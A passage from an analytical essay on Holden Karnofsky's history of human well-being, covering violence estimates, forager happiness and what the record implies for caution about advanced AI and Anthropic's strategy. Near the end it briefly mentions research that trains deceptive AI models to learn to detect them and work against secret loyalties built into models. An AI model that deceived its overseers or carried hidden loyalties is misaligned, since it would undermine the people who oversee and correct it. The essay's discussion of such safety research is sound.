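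| Century | Wars and atrocities, world | Deadliest event (share of deaths) | Homicide, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 3.5 | Mideast slave trade (95%) | No figure |
| 13th | 98.0 | Genghis Khan's conquests (90%) | 32 |
| 14th | 54.7 | Timur's conquests (56%) | 32 |
| 15th | 20.8 | Timur's conquests (29%) | 41 |
| 16th | 30.4 | Atlantic slave trade (30%) | 19 |
| 17th | 104.9 | Fall of the Ming dynasty (48%) | No figure |
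| 18th | 33.3 | Famines in British India (34%) | 3.2 |

These rates depend heavily on a few disputed death tolls. White attributes 40 million deaths to Genghis Khan, but Karnofsky quotes another estimate of 11 to 15 million, which would cut the 13th-century rate from 98 to between 34 and 43. The 8th century has a rate of 37.6, mostly because of the An Lushan rebellion in China. White at first counted 36 million dead in that war, which would have made the 8th century the bloodiest of all. He later lowered the figure, partly because the government may have lost track of many taxpayers who were still alive.

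Early massacres are also more likely to have gone unrecorded. Karnofsky accepts this but doubts that historians have missed any as large as the worst on the list.

To estimate all violent deaths, Karnofsky had to guess the world's homicide rate. He assumed 100 per 100,000 people before the 13th century. He set this far above the earliest European averages because courts must have missed many killings, and because 14th-century Oxford and 17th-century colonial America both had rates of about 100 or more. In his preferred version, homicide then fell before 1800 only in Europe, which had about a fifth of the world's people. If Europe's 18th-century rate was 3.2, total violent deaths worldwide rose from about 104 per 100,000 people in the 11th century to about 114 in the 18th. In his alternative version, homicide fell everywhere as it did in Europe, and the 18th-century total is 37.

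The trend therefore depends on murder rates in Asia and Africa, for which Karnofsky had no early data. It depends just as much on his starting figure. If the world's homicide rate was 32 before it began to fall, the 11th-century total is about 36. That total would have risen to about 60 by the 18th century if only Europe became safer, and would have barely changed if the whole world did. In 2015 Karnofsky thought that larger atrocities had probably not cancelled out the whole decline in everyday violence, but by 2021 he thought they might have.

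A reader, Kieron George, found it suspicious that the smallest and largest kinds of violence both mattered so much while everything in between was left out. Karnofsky replied that he had no data on mid-sized violence, but guessed that it killed fewer people than either of the others. He added that if two groups in the United States fought and many people died, officials would record the deaths as homicides. That is a weak answer for the Middle Ages, when many places had no authority that could have prosecuted a raid or a feud. In 2015, Karnofsky had used the figure of 100 as a minimum for homicide and small-scale war combined. Comparing that total with later court records, which leave out small wars, would exaggerate the decline.

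In a comment on the GiveWell essay, the economist David Roodman doubted that most people would call a famine violence, even one that a government caused. Excluding the famines in British India lowers the 18th-century rate for wars and atrocities from 33 to 22. Karnofsky answered that he and Pinker had both left such decisions to White, which makes their figures comparable but leaves open whether they measure violence.

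The bans on torture are firmer evidence of change. Karnofsky gives two dates for them, and the 1700s is right for the main wave, since Prussia, Austria and France all abolished judicial torture between 1740 and 1789. These laws affected far fewer people than war or disease did, but they suggest that European attitudes to cruelty were changing.

### The world outside Europe after 1500

Nearly all of Karnofsky's signs of improvement after 1300 come from Europe. In *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023), Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argue that welfare fell across much of the world during these centuries. They examined wages, height and death rates in Europe, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and China from the 16th century on, and found that in every region wages and height fell and early deaths increased as people were drawn into the capitalist world economy. They also reject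 the idea that about 90% of people lived in extreme poverty before the 19th century, and so disagree with the line Muehlhauser drew for poverty.

Sullivan and Hickel's wage data come from unskilled workers in towns, while most people at the time lived in the countryside. In the Americas, conquest and new diseases arrived together with European trade, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from capitalism itself. But for Karnofsky's question, the direction of the trend matters more than its cause. If they are right about the trend, the average person in the world may have become worse off after 1500 even as average income rose.

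Karnofsky's own table gives their argument some support. The Atlantic slave trade and the conquest of the Americas account for 55% of the deaths from wars and atrocities that he counts in the 16th century, when homicide in Europe fell by half.

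## What the record implies for technology and AI

Karnofsky's post does not discuss AI. The connection comes from his other work, mainly an interview he gave in the summer of 2021, before the series began, and an essay he published partway through it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky described the curve he would later draw and called its recent rise "a temporary phase". He said this history is a little less favorable to just making more technology without much planning, and a little more favorable to the view that "human history is a mess" and people should think about what comes next. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice organization whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy.

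The clear gains in quality of life cover only about 200 years, and the rise of farming, the one earlier change of similar size, probably made the average life worse. Past progress is therefore weak assurance that another sudden change will help. The assurance would be stronger if growing knowledge and wealth had improved life throughout history, in many kinds of society. Karnofsky thinks it is not quite right that a "long, robust history" shows technology making life better. This removes one reason for confidence about AI, but it does not imply that AI will do harm.

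### The case for rowing

In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, published on Cold Takes on 9 November 2021, Karnofsky compares the world to a ship and describes five ways to help the people on board. Rowing moves the ship faster toward wherever it is going, steering picks a better destination, anchoring keeps the ship where it is, equity makes relations on board fairer, and mutiny challenges whoever runs it. Which helps most depends on where the ship is heading, and he wanted a long history of quality of life partly to find that out.

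Karnofsky finds it reasonable to be suspicious of "rowing", his term for advancing technology and economic growth. Many of its keenest supporters are investors and company founders who get rich from it, and he can list harms from wealth and technology about as easily as benefits. Even time saved on housework may go into competing for money and status. The best argument he can find for rowing is that it has worked, or as he puts it, "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well." He says that in the year 0, it would have been far from obvious to him that more wealth and technology would improve life.

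The evidence that life has improved since 1800 is strong. In his review of the industrial era, Karnofsky found that extreme poverty has fallen worldwide since 1820, and that child mortality has fallen and literacy has risen since 1800. The few exceptions are obesity, which has increased since 1975, and suicide rates, which have stayed mostly unchanged since 1950. He guesses that jobs and romantic relationships have improved too, because people have far more choice now, but he has no good data on either.

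Supporters of general progress can add that nobody has to foresee the benefits. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), Karnofsky described how the Rockefeller Foundation funded crop-yield research in Mexico that started the Green Revolution, which is generally credited with saving a billion people from starvation. He doubted that he would have recognized the research's promise at the time. If the best results are this hard to predict, speeding up research in general may do more good than trying to choose the right projects. The last two centuries also resemble the next few decades much more than the Neolithic does, so they should probably count for more.

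Karnofsky accepts most of this for ordinary progress, which he expects to keep making life better for at least the next few decades. He makes an exception for a dramatic acceleration of progress, which he would meet "with caution rather than excitement".

### Why AI might bring a sudden change

Karnofsky had already argued that such an acceleration was likely. In his "most important century" series, also from 2021, he claims that AI could make this century the most consequential in human history. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a more than 50% chance that AI will be able to do all the key tasks in advancing science and technology this century. He said the result could be like thousands of years of change in a much shorter time.

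The number of people who can do research grows slowly, and training each of them takes decades. If AI systems could do the same work, companies could run as many copies as their computers allowed, and the copies could help design better AI and better computers. Growth would then speed up instead of staying at a few percent a year. *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* points out that people today are used to constant growth, although growth accelerated through much of history.

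Constant growth cannot last, as Karnofsky argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking in August 2025, according to a summary of *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would become about 10^86 times as large, but the galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. The past two centuries are therefore an unusual period, whether it ends in faster growth, stagnation or collapse.

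Some well-informed people expect much less from AI. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts economic growth of 3% to 5% a year, compared with the 20% to 30% that some optimists expect. The economy would double in about 18 years at 4% growth and in about three at 25%. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits the pace of AI progress. Developers have to wait for AI systems to fail in real use before they can learn from those failures, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

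If Clark is right about growth, AI may turn out to be the kind of gradual progress that Karnofsky expects to go well.

### How much two transitions can show

Farming and industry are only two cases, so they are weak evidence about the next transition. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for someone who starts with no idea of the odds, gives a rough estimate. After *s* good outcomes in *n* cases, the chance that the next one is good is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If both transitions had improved life, the chance that a third would do so would be 3/4. If Karnofsky is right about farming and only industry improved life, the chance drops only to 1/2. The formula also treats the cases as alike, and AI may have little in common with either farming or industry.

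The two cases also don't support the idea that speed itself is dangerous. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so few people could have noticed the change in their lifetimes. Industrialization was much faster and went much better. Karnofsky's worry about acceleration therefore needs another basis, such as people having less time to notice and correct mistakes.

Modern gains may also have depended on institutions that early farmers lacked. In his ship essay, Karnofsky finds much of modern progress hard to imagine without deliberate efforts to share wealth and power, and he counts civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid as huge successes. This explanation is encouraging for AI because those institutions still exist. But it also implies that new technology was not enough by itself, and institutions that took generations to build may not adapt in a few years.

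Another objection is that Karnofsky's curve follows the average person and so leaves out population growth. Farming allowed the population to grow from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to roughly a billion in 1800. Some philosophers judge an outcome by its total well-being, which is the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. Even if the average life in 1800 had been only a quarter as good as a forager's, the total would have been more than 60 times as high. On that view, farming would count as a success, provided those lives were worth living. Foragers whose grandchildren became worse off might have disagreed, and people facing an AI transition have the same reason to care about the average.

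Progress could also improve life for centuries while hastening a catastrophe that ends it, and records of living standards would not show this risk beforehand. Karnofsky shares the view, argued in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, that the greatest threats to humanity's survival now come from its own technology. This is a stronger reason for caution about AI than anything that happened to early farmers, and it would hold even if farming had made everyone better off.

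### Why steer, if steering has failed before

Karnofsky admits that steering has an unimpressive record. Communist governments claimed to be heading for a particular utopia, with terrible results. He also knows of hardly any cases in which people foresaw a development more than 10 or 20 years away and successfully acted on it. Others have suggested the protection of the ozone layer and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as examples.

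Karnofsky favors steering anyway, mainly because he thinks the most important events ahead are easier to foresee than they were in the past. He expects climate change and advanced AI to have enormous consequences, and thinks both are likely this century. He adds that today's forecasters are more rigorous than earlier ones, and that few people work this way. One result is an interest in developing some technologies quickly and others slowly, or only after safeguards exist.

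Karnofsky trusts rowing because of its record, but he trusts steering despite what the record shows. His main reason for treating them differently has held up fairly well, because AI has advanced quickly in the five years since he wrote. But people can see a danger clearly and still not know how to avoid it. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview, he conceded that longtermists, who give priority to humanity's long-run future, had no long list of concrete things they wanted to change.

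His definition of steering also combines two activities with different records. Campaigners against slavery and for civil rights sought specific remedies for a specific wrong, and often succeeded. Communist planners tried to rebuild whole societies according to a theory, and their certainty made it easy to ignore signs of failure. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people tend to forget narrow campaigns that failed. Still, it suggests that preparing for pandemics or testing AI systems for dangerous behavior is a safer kind of steering than designing the ideal future.

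Planning far ahead also matters less if change is slow, because people can deal with problems as they appear. In *Holden Karnofsky's four part playbook for dealing with AI* (2023), Karnofsky said that much of the case for planning in advance relies on the theory that AI could move a lot faster than anyone expects.

### Whether life today beats life as a forager

Karnofsky's view that progress has been good overall depends on life now being better than it was before farming. He compares recent foragers mainly with people in rich countries, which favors the present. But foragers have higher child mortality than any country today.

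| Measure | Recent foragers | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before age 15 | About 35% | Under 1% in rich countries, at most 15% in any country |
| Average height of men | Under 160 cm in 6 of 7 societies | About 175 cm in the United States |
| Violent deaths per 100,000 people per year | 42 to 330 in three nomadic societies | 7.4 to 35.4 worldwide |

The gap in violence is less certain than the others, since the lowest forager rate is close to the highest estimate for the world today. Foragers may have had less obesity and heart disease, but Karnofsky would rather have today's diseases, which kill fewer people early. He also rejects the idea that people must have been happiest in the conditions in which they evolved, because natural selection favors reproductive success, and people can reproduce successfully while hungry, sick and violent.

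None of this measures how foragers felt. After a reader pointed him to a survey of forager happiness, Karnofsky discussed it in a short November 2021 post, *Hunter-gatherer happiness*. In the survey, reported in *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020), 145 Hadza foragers and 156 Poles answered four questions about happiness. The Hadza averaged 5.83 on a 7-point scale, higher than the Poles and every other society in the paper's comparison.

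Karnofsky doubted that the result would survive more research. It was one study of one society, and the Hadza may have understood the questions, or their role in the study, differently. Those are good reasons for caution. Researchers who survey many forager groups would also expect to find a few very happy ones by chance. His other doubts are weaker. He found the score surprisingly high and noted that people in richer countries usually report being happier, but the survey was testing whether that pattern extends to foragers.

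A later study makes the Hadza result look less like a fluke. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with very low incomes* (Galbraith et al., 2024) surveyed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities around the world, and many of the communities reported average life satisfaction comparable to that of wealthy countries. But many of the people surveyed farm or herd animals for a living, so the study is better evidence that people can be satisfied without much money than that life was good before farming.

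People may also get used to their circumstances. An essay on OUPblog argues that a new technology can greatly increase the happiness of the first generation to use it, but that much of the gain disappears as later generations take it for granted. If so, foragers and modern city dwellers could report similar happiness despite very different lives. Someone who cares only about happiness would then conclude that technology has achieved little. Karnofsky also counts health and survival, so he would still count the deaths of a third of children heavily against forager life.

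He still thought more surveys were well worth doing. Foragers lived before almost all technology, so if they were better off than people today, everything invented since would have left the average person worse off, even counting the gains since 1800. If dozens of studies using different methods agreed with the Hadza result, he would want much more money spent on finding out why. For example, volunteers could try parts of a forager's way of life to see whether they became happier. If life before farming turned out to have been a kind of paradise, he wrote, people should try harder to undo technological advances and recreate what had made it good.

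### What Karnofsky has said since

According to the summary of his 2025 Clearer Thinking interview, Karnofsky still thinks life may have become more violent and less well nourished when people settled down to farm. In the same summary, he warned that new technologies such as human-level AI could do unforeseen harm, even though growth has generally been good. He wanted safety efforts to focus on AI and biological weapons instead of restricting innovation broadly.

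He explained the exception for AI more fully in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 while he worked at Anthropic. With almost all technologies, he would like people to race ahead and fix problems as they arise. He thinks AI is different because it could become the second species, after humans, that can transform the world. Asked to rate how well humanity was handling this on a scale of 0 to 10, he answered "pretty close to a 0". He still put the odds of a good outcome at about 50% if people stay reckless. His reasons for caution in the interview do not depend on whether early farmers were worse off than foragers.

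By 2025 he also had a more definite idea of how to steer. He listed 39 projects he wanted to see, such as training deceptive AI models to learn how to detect them, and preventing anyone from building secret loyalties into a model. Most are narrow and have checkable results, which addresses part of his 2021 complaint.

However, Karnofsky's employer, Anthropic, is also working hard to advance AI. He would like AI progress to be slower, all else being equal, but he thinks too many developers want to race for one company's restraint to matter. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He argues that by staying at the frontier, Anthropic can develop cheap safety measures that competitors might adopt and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do.

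In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes the company's approach less favorably, saying that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then plans to pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 accepts that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for the research that is supposed to justify the race. Karnofsky has a conflict of interest in this dispute, because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in its success.
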